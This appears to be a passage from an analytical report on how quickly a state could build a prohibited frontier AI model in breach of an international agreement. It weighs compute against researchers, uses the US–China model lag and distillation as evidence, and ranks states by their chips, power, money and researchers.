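| Sample or method | σ with compute measured directly | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Correction using local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

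They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, so in that row even directly measured compute is a complement to researchers. The standard error is 0.10, so the true value could also be exactly 1. The method of calculating the price of compute therefore affects the conclusion almost as much as the choice of model.

### Better evidence on σ

Another study, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), appears to show that compute alone sets the pace of progress. It measures progress by the length of software task that AI agents can complete half the time, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Task length and compute both grew at steady rates up to 2025. In the study's model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length.

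This result depends on the assumption that experimental compute is the only input to research. An appendix adds researchers and shows that the equation stays the same if their number grows as fast as compute, so the historical trend can't separate the effects of the two inputs. Whitfill and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that task length rose fairly steadily with training compute. The methods were the same within each family, so this is evidence about running a known method rather than finding a new one.

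Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the 2025 estimates of σ inconclusive. They propose that AI companies give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also consider experiments the best way to get better evidence.

A cheaper suggestion is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But a doubling is probably too small to reveal σ. With equal weights, twice the researchers would raise research output by 33 per cent at a σ of 0.5, 41 per cent at a σ of 1 and 50 per cent if σ is infinite. Few managers could tell these gains apart. A question about a tenfold increase would be more informative, because ten times the researchers would multiply output by 1.8, 3.2 and 5.5, respectively.

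### What unlimited researchers could add

Below a σ of 1, there is a ceiling on what extra researchers can achieve, as with any surplus input. In the CES formula, the term for researchers shrinks to zero as their number grows without limit. If w is the weight on compute, this leaves:

highest possible output = compute ratio × (1/w)^(σ/(1 − σ))

With equal weights, w is 0.5. At a σ of 0.5, the state with a tenth of the compute can reach at most 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 of the reference project's research speed. At a ρ of −0.4 (a σ of about 0.71), the limit is 0.1 × 2^2.5 = 0.57. In the earlier example, these limits on research speed correspond to breakout times of 33 and 30 months.

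The state's research speed may also be well below the ceiling. At a σ of 0.71, twice the required researchers give a speed of 0.29, and the state would need vastly more people to get close to the ceiling of 0.57. At a σ of 0.5, twice the required researchers already give 0.19, close to the ceiling of 0.2.

The ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a ρ of −0.2, or a σ of 0.83, at which unlimited researchers would speed up progress about 30 times. For the state with a tenth of the compute, this raises the ceiling to 3.2 times the reference speed. An analyst who only knows that σ is between 0.7 and 0.85 therefore can't tell whether enough researchers could make up for the missing chips.

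### The objection about the starting point

Critics object that the ceiling depends on where the analyst starts. An economist at an AI company with today's chips and a single, rather slow researcher could use the same formula, with equal weights and a σ of 0.71, to conclude that unlimited researchers would speed up the company's work by at most 5.7 times. But today's companies, with the same chips and a finite number of researchers, surely work more than 5.7 times as fast as that company would. It would be quite a coincidence if equal weights happened to be right for today's companies.

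Defenders of the formula reply that equal weights make sense only when neither input is very scarce. AI companies today pay very high salaries for good researchers, and those researchers ask for more compute, so both inputs still seem valuable. In the company with one researcher, extra compute would be nearly useless, so its weight should be close to zero. If the analyst recalculates the weights when changing the starting point, the ceiling stays at the same absolute level.

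Analysts can still use the formula despite the objection, but only if they have a reason for the weights, and spending data can provide one. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage rise in research output from 1 per cent more of that input, which is the input's weight at the starting point. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would leave up to two-thirds for compute.

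Older evidence also suggests a substantial weight on compute. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) studied 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021. It estimates that research using deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, would be about five times as capital-intensive as American research in science and engineering. Equipment accounts for 3 to 20 per cent of spending in most of those fields. The paper's growth model assumes a σ of 1, so the result is more useful for choosing the weight than for estimating σ.

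The weight makes a large difference to the ceiling for the state with a tenth of the compute:

| Weight on compute | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 | Ceiling at σ = 0.71 | Ceiling at σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 0.30 | 1.56 | 24 |
| One-half | 0.20 | 0.57 | 3.2 |
| Two-thirds | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.76 |

With two-thirds of the weight on compute, the state stays below the reference speed in every column.

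Critics also argue that a low σ doesn't fit the history of AI. They roughly estimate that compute for experiments grew about a hundred-million-fold in 13 years, while research labour grew perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousand-fold. If σ were well below 1, compute would have been so scarce at the start that extra researchers added almost nothing, which is hard to believe. Companies would also have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper, but that share grew.

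Counting near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute answers much of this objection. The largest training runs grew along with research compute, so the number of experiments a company could run at close to that size probably changed much less. If so, companies had to keep spending more just to run the same number. This defence may well be right, but there is almost no data for the version of the model it relies on.

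### From companies to states

In principle, σ describes how research works, so it should be the same for a state that can't buy chips at any price as for a company that can. But the companies in the data were never in the position of a state breaking an agreement. In 2016, OpenAI had little compute by today's standards, but it was competing with other small projects. A breakout state has to use little compute to match a model that already required a great deal.

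In the near-frontier version of the model, the breakout time depends on which training run the experiments must be close to in size. If they must be close to the reference run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a state with a tenth of the compute can run a tenth as many experiments as the reference project, and a σ of zero slows its research to a tenth of the reference speed. But the state is looking for a method that works in a run a tenth of that size. If its experiments only need to be close to the size of its own run, it can run as many as the reference project. Its experiment ratio is then 1, its research goes at the reference speed, and its breakout time falls from 33 months to 23, even though σ is still zero.

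Which of these is more accurate depends on how well improvements work at different model sizes. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson treats whether the important improvements carry over from small models to large ones as a central question. One study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that algorithmic efficiency grew by 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. Some improvements therefore help large models more, and a state that trains a smaller one would miss part of the benefit. At 1.5 times a year, waiting for better methods would save the state in the example very little.

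The estimates also treat all employees as equivalent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) criticises the standard model of research for the same assumption, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. A state could quickly double its headcount by moving programmers from other work, but an estimate based on the staff of four leading companies would greatly overstate what those programmers could contribute.

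Only one of those companies, DeepSeek, worked under export controls, and the data include it only from 2023. The sample therefore contains very little evidence of how researchers cope when money can't buy enough chips. Chinese companies' results with less compute are better evidence, though they also reflect what the companies learned from American models.

### When AI agents do the research

All these estimates assume that researchers are people. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems contributed nothing to research labour before 2025, and they leave out 2024 in one test because it is a borderline case. Since then, AI agents have taken over part of the work. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

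AI agents run on chips, so compute now supplies labour as well as experiments:

research labour = human researchers + AI researchers the chips can run

Suppose that in the reference project, AI agents do nine-tenths of the research work and people do one-tenth. The state with twice the people and a tenth of the chips then has 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.29 of the required labour, compared with 2 when people do all the work. If it also has a tenth of the compute for experiments, its research speed falls from 0.82 to 0.19 at a σ of 2.58.

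If AI agents did all the research, the state would have a tenth of the labour and a tenth of the experiments, so its research speed would be 0.1 at every value of σ. A bottleneck model based on compute would then give the right answer even if researchers could easily substitute for compute, because the state would have no separate supply of researchers.

A state with plenty of chips but few experts is in the opposite position. State C in the earlier example has 1.5 times the required chips but only a fifth of the required researchers. If AI agents do nine-tenths of the work, its labour ratio rises from 0.2 to 1.37. This assumes that the state has an AI model as good as the reference project's and enough chips for both agents and experiments.

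People may remain necessary for some of the work, however. Tadepalli models research as a set of complementary tasks, only some of which AI can do. Human researchers are then the scarce input, and even unlimited AI labour can't raise research output above:

human researchers ÷ (share of tasks only people can do)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily one research task replaces another. Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, taken mainly from existing economic models rather than new measurements. At 0.61, the ceiling is about six times what the people could do alone if AI can do half the tasks, and more than 360 times if it can do nine-tenths of them. A shortage of experts may therefore stop limiting a state with ample compute well before AI can do every research task.

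A state with a fixed stock of chips could still speed up its AI progress if better models helped it make further improvements. Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is below 1, experimental compute eventually limits this process unless each discovery also makes the next one sufficiently easier. In Tadepalli's simulations, progress with fixed chips and staff keeps accelerating in 49 per cent of cases. But that model leaves out experimental compute, the input such a state would lack, and Tadepalli does not treat the 49 per cent as a probability.

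Cunningham and colleagues find that AI progress probably cannot yet keep accelerating by itself. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. In their model, self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra point on the index to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive, which is likely an overestimate. That works out to about 9 per cent a point over a gain of 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise, so their finding may not hold for a breakout several years from now.

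Tadepalli's central estimate is that a given amount of compute also does about 2.5 times as much AI work each year as it did the year before. At that rate, the state with a tenth of the chips would have as much AI labour after two and a half years as the reference project has today. The whole breakout takes about that long in the earlier calculation.

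## What the gap between American and Chinese models shows

The United States and China are the closest thing to a test of these formulas on whole countries. American AI companies have many times more compute than Chinese ones, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind. This seems to count against the bottleneck model, though how much depends on how analysts count chips and on what Chinese companies get from American ones.

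### How far behind Chinese models are

The usual measure of the lag is how long ago an American model first matched today's best Chinese model. Epoch AI calculates the lag from its Capabilities Index. Since 2023 it has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates a shorter gap. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the institute found in 2026 that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute and Epoch could both be right, because Epoch's figure is an average since 2023 and the institute's covers only open-weight models on the Chinese side.

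Some measures make the gap look tiny. The Next Web (2026) reports from Stanford's AI Index that the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7 per cent apart in March 2026 on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The American model had 1,503 points and the Chinese one 1,464. The percentage means little because Arena's scale, like chess ratings, has no natural zero. A 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the same figure for GPT-5 against GPT-5-mini, its smaller and cheaper version, and notes that mini models do quite a bit worse on some other tests.

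The measured gap also depends on the date of the comparison. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world shortly after its release in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). Comparing release dates can also understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch's seven-month estimate because American companies often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

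scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, defines the gap as the time one country takes to develop the capabilities another already has. That is closer to a breakout time than the usual measure, which looks back to find an old American model of equal ability. The two give the same number only if the lag stays constant.

### From a compute gap to a lag

ChinaTalk reports a 2026 estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP) that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.

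Sixteen times the compute gives a lead of only 13 months because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. The lag therefore grows with the logarithm of the ratio. A formula that fits IFP's two numbers is:

lag in months = 13 × log(compute ratio) ÷ log(16)

Every doubling of the ratio adds 3.25 months. The formula also implies that the leader's effective compute, which combines more chips with better methods, grows 16-fold in 13 months, or about 13-fold a year. If better methods triple effective compute each year, as in the middle estimate of algorithmic progress, growth in the chips devoted to AI would have to multiply it by about 4.3.

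The predicted lag depends on what the ratio compares, and published ratios differ a lot. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* discusses an American advantage of five times. The Institute for Progress itself, in a separate analysis of export policy, estimated an advantage of between 21 and 49 times in AI chips produced in 2026, assuming that China imports and smuggles none. The formula gives these lags:

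| Compute ratio | What it compares | Implied lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | American and Chinese compute, as the AI Futures Project puts it | 7.5 |
| 16 | Top American labs and Chinese labs, including rented chips | 13 |
| 21–49 | Chips produced in 2026, with no exports or smuggling | 14–18 |

With a ratio of 5, compute alone explains Epoch's average lag of seven months almost exactly. With a ratio of 16, it predicts a lag nearly twice as long as the real one, so something else must explain the difference.

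Even the 13-month lag depends on the follower's chips and methods improving as fast as the leader's, which an agreement may prevent. If a state has a sixteenth of the compute of the 100-day reference project and its chips and methods don't improve, its training run takes 1,600 days and it finishes 49 months after the leader. If its methods still improve threefold each year but its chips do not, its best plan is to wait 17 months and train for 11, which puts it 25 months behind. The same shortage of chips can therefore mean a lag of 13, 25 or 49 months in a model where compute is the only bottleneck.

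### What Chinese labs get from outside

IFP attributes the missing months to distillation, in which a lab trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. It estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This agrees with the formula, in which a ratio of 4 implies a lag of 6.5 months.

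Distillation saves compute because American companies have already used the compute needed to find good solutions. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that such techniques take up more than half of American firms' computing, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A Chinese lab that collects the finished solutions can train its model to imitate them without repeating all the failed attempts. A count of Chinese chips therefore leaves out the American chips used to produce those solutions.

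The best evidence on how much distillation saves comes from DeepSeek's R1, a model that solves problems by reasoning step by step. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, and Epoch AI compares the results:

| Model | Active parameters | Mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
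| Middle student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The students kept most of the teacher's ability in mathematics but much less of its ability in science, and the loss in science was greatest for the small students. Epoch estimates that reaching the same science score without distillation would have taken several times as much pre-training compute, and reaching the same mathematics score would have taken several orders of magnitude more. It guesses that across a broad range of skills, distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold but probably not tenfold. IFP's factor of four fits this guess, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because IFP also calibrated its estimate on the R1 experiments.

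Chinese labs seem to have enough material. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Anthropic competes with these firms, though, and China denies extracting capabilities from American models. Alberto points out in *White House's Response to China Lacks Confidence in America* that the White House published no evidence when it accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3.

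People who train models also doubt that distillation explains so much. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), whose author works at the AI company Zyphra and says it distils too, describes distilled data as mostly a way to get a model started. The large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. War on the Rocks similarly attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, not to copying.

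Published methods are a second outside input. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other labs built their own within months. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. But American labs can read DeepSeek's papers too. Epoch also notes that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if copying were enough. IFP's 13-month figure probably already includes the effect of shared methods, because effective compute is hard to grow 13-fold a year with chips alone. If so, published methods can't also explain why the real lag is shorter.

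Rented chips raise the same double-counting problem. The ratio of 16 already includes them, so they can't close the rest of the gap, but they would matter a great deal to an analyst who counted only Chinese-made chips. Live Trading News' *United States vs China* (2026) gives what it describes as IFP's breakdown for the end of 2026, in which China has access to about 4.6 million H100e. Of these, 1.7 million are domestic, and the rest are legal imports, smuggled chips and chips used remotely. If the labs' chips divide in the same way, counting only domestic ones would raise the ratio from 16 to about 42 and the implied lag to 18 months.

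A count of the chips in a country can miss chips that its developers rent abroad. According to 80,000 Hours, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending the training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers containing Nvidia chips there and planned to fly home with the finished model.

Open weights spread all these gains further. Most leading Chinese companies let anyone download their best models. If one company distils an American model and publishes the result, others can build on it without querying the American model themselves. A third country with few chips of its own could do the same, and would then start a breakout from the best model available for download.

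### Efficiency or borrowing

Other analysts give more of the credit to Chinese researchers. Chan, of the Brookings Institution, wrote in testimony to a House committee that China's AI industry focuses more on efficiency, partly because it lacks compute and capital. DeepSeek has produced several widely used techniques that save memory or training compute. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees in China, and more and more of them stay there to work.

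Epoch AI doubts that this gives Chinese labs an advantage. American labs also have good researchers, and they can run more experiments. They pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for local prices. Labs with the most compute also benefit more from methods that work best in large training runs.

The lag can't settle the disagreement, which is easiest to see by applying the formulas from earlier. Suppose Chinese labs have as many good researchers as American ones and a sixteenth of the compute, and that both inputs have equal weights. Treating the output as the Chinese labs' share of American effective compute gives these lags:

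| Formula | σ | Output | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 | 0.06 | 13 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.5 | 0.12 | 10 |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 0.25 | 6.5 |
| Arithmetic mean | infinite | 0.53 | 3 |

The observed lag is consistent with three explanations, just as the data from four companies allowed a σ of roughly zero or 2.58. The first is that σ is 1 and good researchers have made up for many of the missing chips, since the geometric mean matches the lag. The second is that distillation is worth four times the compute, in which case the minimum also gives an output of 4/16, or 0.25, and a lag of 6.5 months. The third is that the real compute ratio is 5, in which case the minimum gives 7.5 months without any help from distillation or better researchers.

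If distillation explains half the gap, stopping it should increase the lag towards 13 months. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, similarly forecasts that a lag of three to six months could almost double, according to Hindustan Times. If Chinese labs are simply more efficient, stopping distillation should hardly change the lag.

American companies began something like this experiment in the autumn of 2026. They hid more of their models' reasoning and got better at detecting mass collection, and Anthropic said early results showed that distillers obtained 90 to 99 per cent less data. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* later reported that the lag might grow to nine months. The best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index of model intelligence, compared with 65 for the best American one.

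That seems to support the distillation explanation, but the United States also tightened its rules on renting chips in the same period, and Zhipu AI reportedly delayed releases because it had less access to chips. Artificial Analysis had also just changed its tests in a way that slightly disadvantaged Chinese models. The limits on distillation are also incomplete. ChinaTalk points out that American companies can hide a model's reasoning but not the code it writes or the tools it uses, and that resellers in China still offer access to Claude. Several more months of data might separate the effects of distillation and rented chips, but only if one of the two restrictions changes without the other.

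### Matching a model and passing it

Leaders of Chinese labs often describe themselves as followers who lack chips. Epoch, discussing America's enormous spending on data centres, quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu AI as saying that the gap with the United States may be "actually widening". Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, is more optimistic and thinks a Chinese company could lead the world within three to five years. But he names chip production and immature software as main bottlenecks, according to Digital Watch's *AI gap reflects China's growing technological ambitions*.

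ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he thought distillation could at best keep narrowing the gap and made it hard to get ahead. Another report said he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House, so his motives may have been mixed.

Distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, which a lab no longer has once it catches up. A follower also knows that what it is trying to build is possible, so it can put its resources into an approach that has already worked, while the leader has to spend some of its resources on ideas that fail. ChinaTalk notes that specialised datasets and reinforcement learning environments often sell for far less a few months after the leading labs first buy them. Epoch concludes that, of the ways a lab with little compute can become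 more efficient, only inventing new methods gives it a chance of overtaking the leader.

Kimi K3 beat Fable on a few tests. Moonshot could still have distilled Fable, though some people took these results as proof that it had not. A lab can start from another model's outputs and then improve on them with its own reinforcement learning. The results show that passing the leader on particular tasks is easier than passing it overall.

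In a breakout, it matters most whether anyone has already built the prohibited model. If an agreement sets its limit just above the best existing models, a state that breaks out has to build something no one has built before, and the seven-month lag is weak evidence of how long that would take. If an American company had built such a model before the agreement and then withdrawn it, the state would at least know that it can be done.

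### When the leader stops

An agreement that stopped American labs from developing new models would also leave Chinese labs without new American models to learn from. ChinaTalk considers a milder case, in which American labs keep developing models but release them six months later. Chinese labs would then lose about six months of new models to copy, so the real gap might stay the same or grow. If the agreement also ended the publication of new methods, Chinese labs would lose that source too.

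If Chinese labs could no longer borrow from American ones, they would still have their saved outputs, published papers and any open-weight models they had downloaded. These might take them close to the last public American model, but they would have to make any further progress themselves. They could replace some of the lost data, since *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* suggests that Chinese experts could write training examples of similar quality. Labs prefer distillation mainly because it is much cheaper and less trouble than managing people. Losing the ability to borrow would therefore slow a Chinese breakout but not prevent it, and analysts should not estimate how long a breakout would take from a lag measured while Chinese labs were still borrowing.

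### What two countries can and cannot show

The comparison rules out a model that counts only China's chips and assumes that chips and methods never improve. Under that model, a 16-fold shortage should put Chinese labs about four years behind, but their actual lag is much shorter. The comparison doesn't show that compute is unimportant, because a bottleneck model that includes growth and outside help fits the observed lag.

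Comparing American and Chinese models can't show how the lag changes with the compute ratio, because the ratio has hardly varied. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that the overall compute gap has stayed about the same over time. To estimate σ, analysts would need to see how the lag changes when the compute gap becomes much larger or smaller while researchers and access to American models stay the same.

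The comparison is also between companies, but a breakout would probably be a national project. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls constrain a single training run less than a whole industry, which needs chips for many models and millions of users. A government that pooled China's chips for one run could have much more compute than any Chinese lab has today, so seven months might be too long an estimate.

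Other states could lag by much more than seven months. China has many experienced researchers and plenty of electricity, so its results can't show how far behind a state that lacks either one would be. Even a state with as many chips as China might fall years behind if it had no one who could turn a published method into a working training run.

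## How the choice of rule reorders states

Ranking real states requires the same four figures for each: the AI chips on its territory, its data-centre power, its researchers with frontier experience and the money it can spend. Published figures cover three of the four for the United States, China and India, but very little for the United Kingdom, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). There seems to be no count of frontier researchers for any country. The choice of rule does not change the order of the three states with usable figures, but it could reverse the order of some of the others, depending on how many researchers they have.

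### What the seven states have

The best figures for chips come from trade records. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. A Hindi explainer on AI's need for chips and electricity, from the Indian news outlet ABP Live, gives the same American share and puts India's at 1.6 per cent, so the Indian figure probably comes from the same data.

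Converting these shares into chips requires a world total. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the total had passed 15 million H100e. Epoch AI's study of smuggling implies a higher total of about 22 million, since it describes 660,000 H100e as roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Using these two totals, the United States would have between 10.8 and 15.8 million H100e, China between 1.5 and 2.2 million, and India between 240,000 and 350,000. The world's stock grows 3.3-fold each year, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, so all three must have more by now.

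Two other estimates for China include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk estimates 2.8 million H100e, and its *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* puts the rented share at two-fifths, which leaves about 1.7 million in China. The Institute for Progress estimates 4.6 million, of which 1 million are in foreign clouds, so 3.6 million would be in China.

Analysts can also add up the chips in known clusters (large groups of AI chips at one site), but this misses most of the stock. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) shows 1,079,000 H100e for the United States in October 2025, about a tenth of the figure from trade records. It shows 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other six G7 countries together. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the Chinese cluster data are a lower bound.

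The 79,000 figure includes the United Kingdom and is the closest to a British figure. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe appear to have less computing power than one American site, the cluster Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. They know of no major concentration of AI chips operating in South Korea.

Chris McGuire, a former White House official whom ChinaTalk interviewed, ranks Singapore third in the world for chip imports relative to the size of its economy. But he also calls South-East Asia a smuggling hub, so import figures don't show how many chips stay in Singapore. Egan describes a 2025 deal that would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, but this doesn't show how many chips the UAE already has.

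Careless counts of a state's compute can be badly wrong. TRG Datacenters' *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025* gives the United States 39.7 million H100e, well over the world total for that year, probably because it includes planned clusters. Counting data centres is no more reliable, since it ranks the United Kingdom, with 523 in 2025, above China, with 449, according to Stanford AI Index figures reported in La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos*.

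Power figures mostly cover all data centres, not just those for AI. The International Energy Agency forecasts, according to ABP Live, that American data centres will use 240 terawatt-hours more in 2030 than in 2024, a rise of 130 per cent, and Chinese ones 175 more, a rise of 170 per cent. These increases imply that American data centres used about 185 terawatt-hours in 2024 and Chinese ones 103, or 21 and 12 gigawatts on average. India's data centres had a capacity of nearly 1.8 gigawatts by mid-2026, according to Mint's *The great compute buildout*. Capacity is always higher than average use, so this comparison slightly overstates India's position. For AI alone, *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) found 9.2 gigawatts in the United States in 2024, out of 13.8 worldwide.

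No source counts frontier researchers, even approximately. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) reproduces a chart from The Economist showing where first authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, work. Its ten countries include the United States, China and the United Kingdom, but none of the other four states. Most of these authors have never worked on a frontier model. Abecassis and colleagues note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The 87 would include someone born in India who works in California.

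Spending figures are easier to find but hard to compare. A Goldman Sachs forecast in Live Trading News puts 2026 spending on AI infrastructure and related investment at $764 billion for the five largest American cloud companies and $102 billion for four Chinese companies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the American figure at about $670 billion. Mint reports that companies have committed more than $100 billion to data centres in India, but they will spend it over several years.

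| State | AI chips on its territory (H100e) | Data-centre power | Frontier researchers | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10.8–15.8 million (end of 2025) | 21 GW (2024) | – | $670–764 billion (2026) |
| China | 1.5–3.6 million (2025–26) | 12 GW (2024) | – | $102 billion (2026) |
| India | 240,000–350,000 (end of 2025) | 1.8 GW (mid-2026) | – | Over $100 billion, over several years |
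| United Kingdom | – | – | – | – |
| South Korea | No major site known (June 2026) | – | – | – |
| Singapore | – | – | – | – |
| UAE | – (deal for 500,000 Nvidia chips a year) | – (5 GW planned) | – | – |

A dash means that none of the works named above gives a usable national figure.

### Three states that keep their order

The reference project needs 165,000 H100e, 230 megawatts, and about $6 billion for its computing cluster. NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* cites a cost of more than $7 billion for 200,000 chips, and Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading cluster of 2026 will cost $5.7 billion.

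The table below divides each state's inputs by these requirements. It uses the lowest chip figures that come from trade records, the higher American spending figure, and the assumption that companies spread their $100 billion in India over five years. It leaves out researchers and weights the other three inputs equally. The results illustrate the formulas and are not published estimates.

| State | Chips | Power | Money | Minimum | σ = 0.5 | Geometric mean | Weighted sum |
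|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 65 | 92 | 127 | 65 | 88 | 91 | 95 |
| China | 9.1 | 51 | 17 | 9.1 | 16 | 20 | 26 |
| India | 1.5 | 7.8 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

The order is the same in every column because the United States has more of each input than China, and China has more of each than India. Under all four formulas, raising a ratio never lowers the output. So:

if state A's ratio is at least as high as state B's for every input, A's output is at least as high as B's, whatever the σ and the weights

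Economists call this dominance. Where it holds, negotiators who only need to know which state is closer to breakout don't have to agree on σ. The size of the gap still depends on the formula. China's output is 6 times India's under both the minimum and the weighted sum, but American output is 7 times China's under the minimum and less than 4 times under the weighted sum.

If each of two states leads on at least one input, the choice of rule can change their order. With a weighted sum, an analyst can put either state first by giving nearly all the weight to an input on which it leads.

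An output of 65 means that the United States has enough chips for 65 such projects at once, not that it could finish one project 65 times as fast. Most of that surplus is irrelevant to a breakout estimate, and it can distort a weighted sum. Money alone makes up 45 per cent of the American total, even though no project could usefully spend 127 times its budget.

A second run therefore caps every ratio at 2, which still gives credit for a reserve that a state might need for experiments. The United States and China now tie at 2 under all four formulas. India scores 1.5 under the minimum and 1.8 under the other three. All three states have enough chips, power and money for the reference project, provided they could bring the chips together, so analysts can learn little from these inputs about which state would finish first.

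China stays ahead of India under all four formulas even when money is measured by private AI investment, because it has so many more chips and so much more power. Live Trading News puts that investment for 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though it notes that Chinese government funds complicate the comparison. On this measure, China's money ratio falls from 17 to 2.1, and money replaces chips as its scarcest input. The ratio is also below India's 3.3, so China no longer dominates India.

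### The United States and China with researchers included

The number of researchers could change the order of the top states. Suppose the reference project needs 500 researchers, as in the earlier examples. The United States would then need about 32,700 people with frontier experience before chips became its scarcest input, and China would need about 4,500. If both countries have fewer than these numbers, as seems likely for the United States at least, the bottleneck rule ranks the two largest AI powers solely by their number of researchers, the only input that nobody has counted.

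If the United States has 2,000 researchers and China has 3,000, China ranks first under the minimum, with an output of 6 to the United States' 4. Both researcher counts are test values with no evidence behind them, chosen to see what happens if China has more. With a σ of 0.5 and four equally weighted inputs, the United States leads 14 to 11, and its lead widens as σ rises. The two countries swap places at a σ of about 0.42.

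Neither result means much for a single model. The two states tie again when ratios are capped at 2, because both have more than twice the researchers they need.

### India, the United Kingdom and the UAE

The smaller states are more likely to have uneven inputs. India seems to have more chips than the United Kingdom, but The Economist's chart suggests that the United Kingdom has more leading researchers. The UAE may soon have more chips than either, but the Atlantic Council's *The new playbook for AI leadership* says it still relies on foreign talent. Some of those foreign researchers might leave if the government broke an agreement.

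A comparison needs a chip figure for the United Kingdom. If it had all 79,000 H100e that Abecassis and colleagues show for the six G7 countries, its chip ratio would be 0.48. This could be too high, because the other five must have some of those chips, or too low, because the count misses most of the world's stock. India's ratio is 1.5. Using only chips and researchers, with equal weights, the United Kingdom ranks above India under these conditions:

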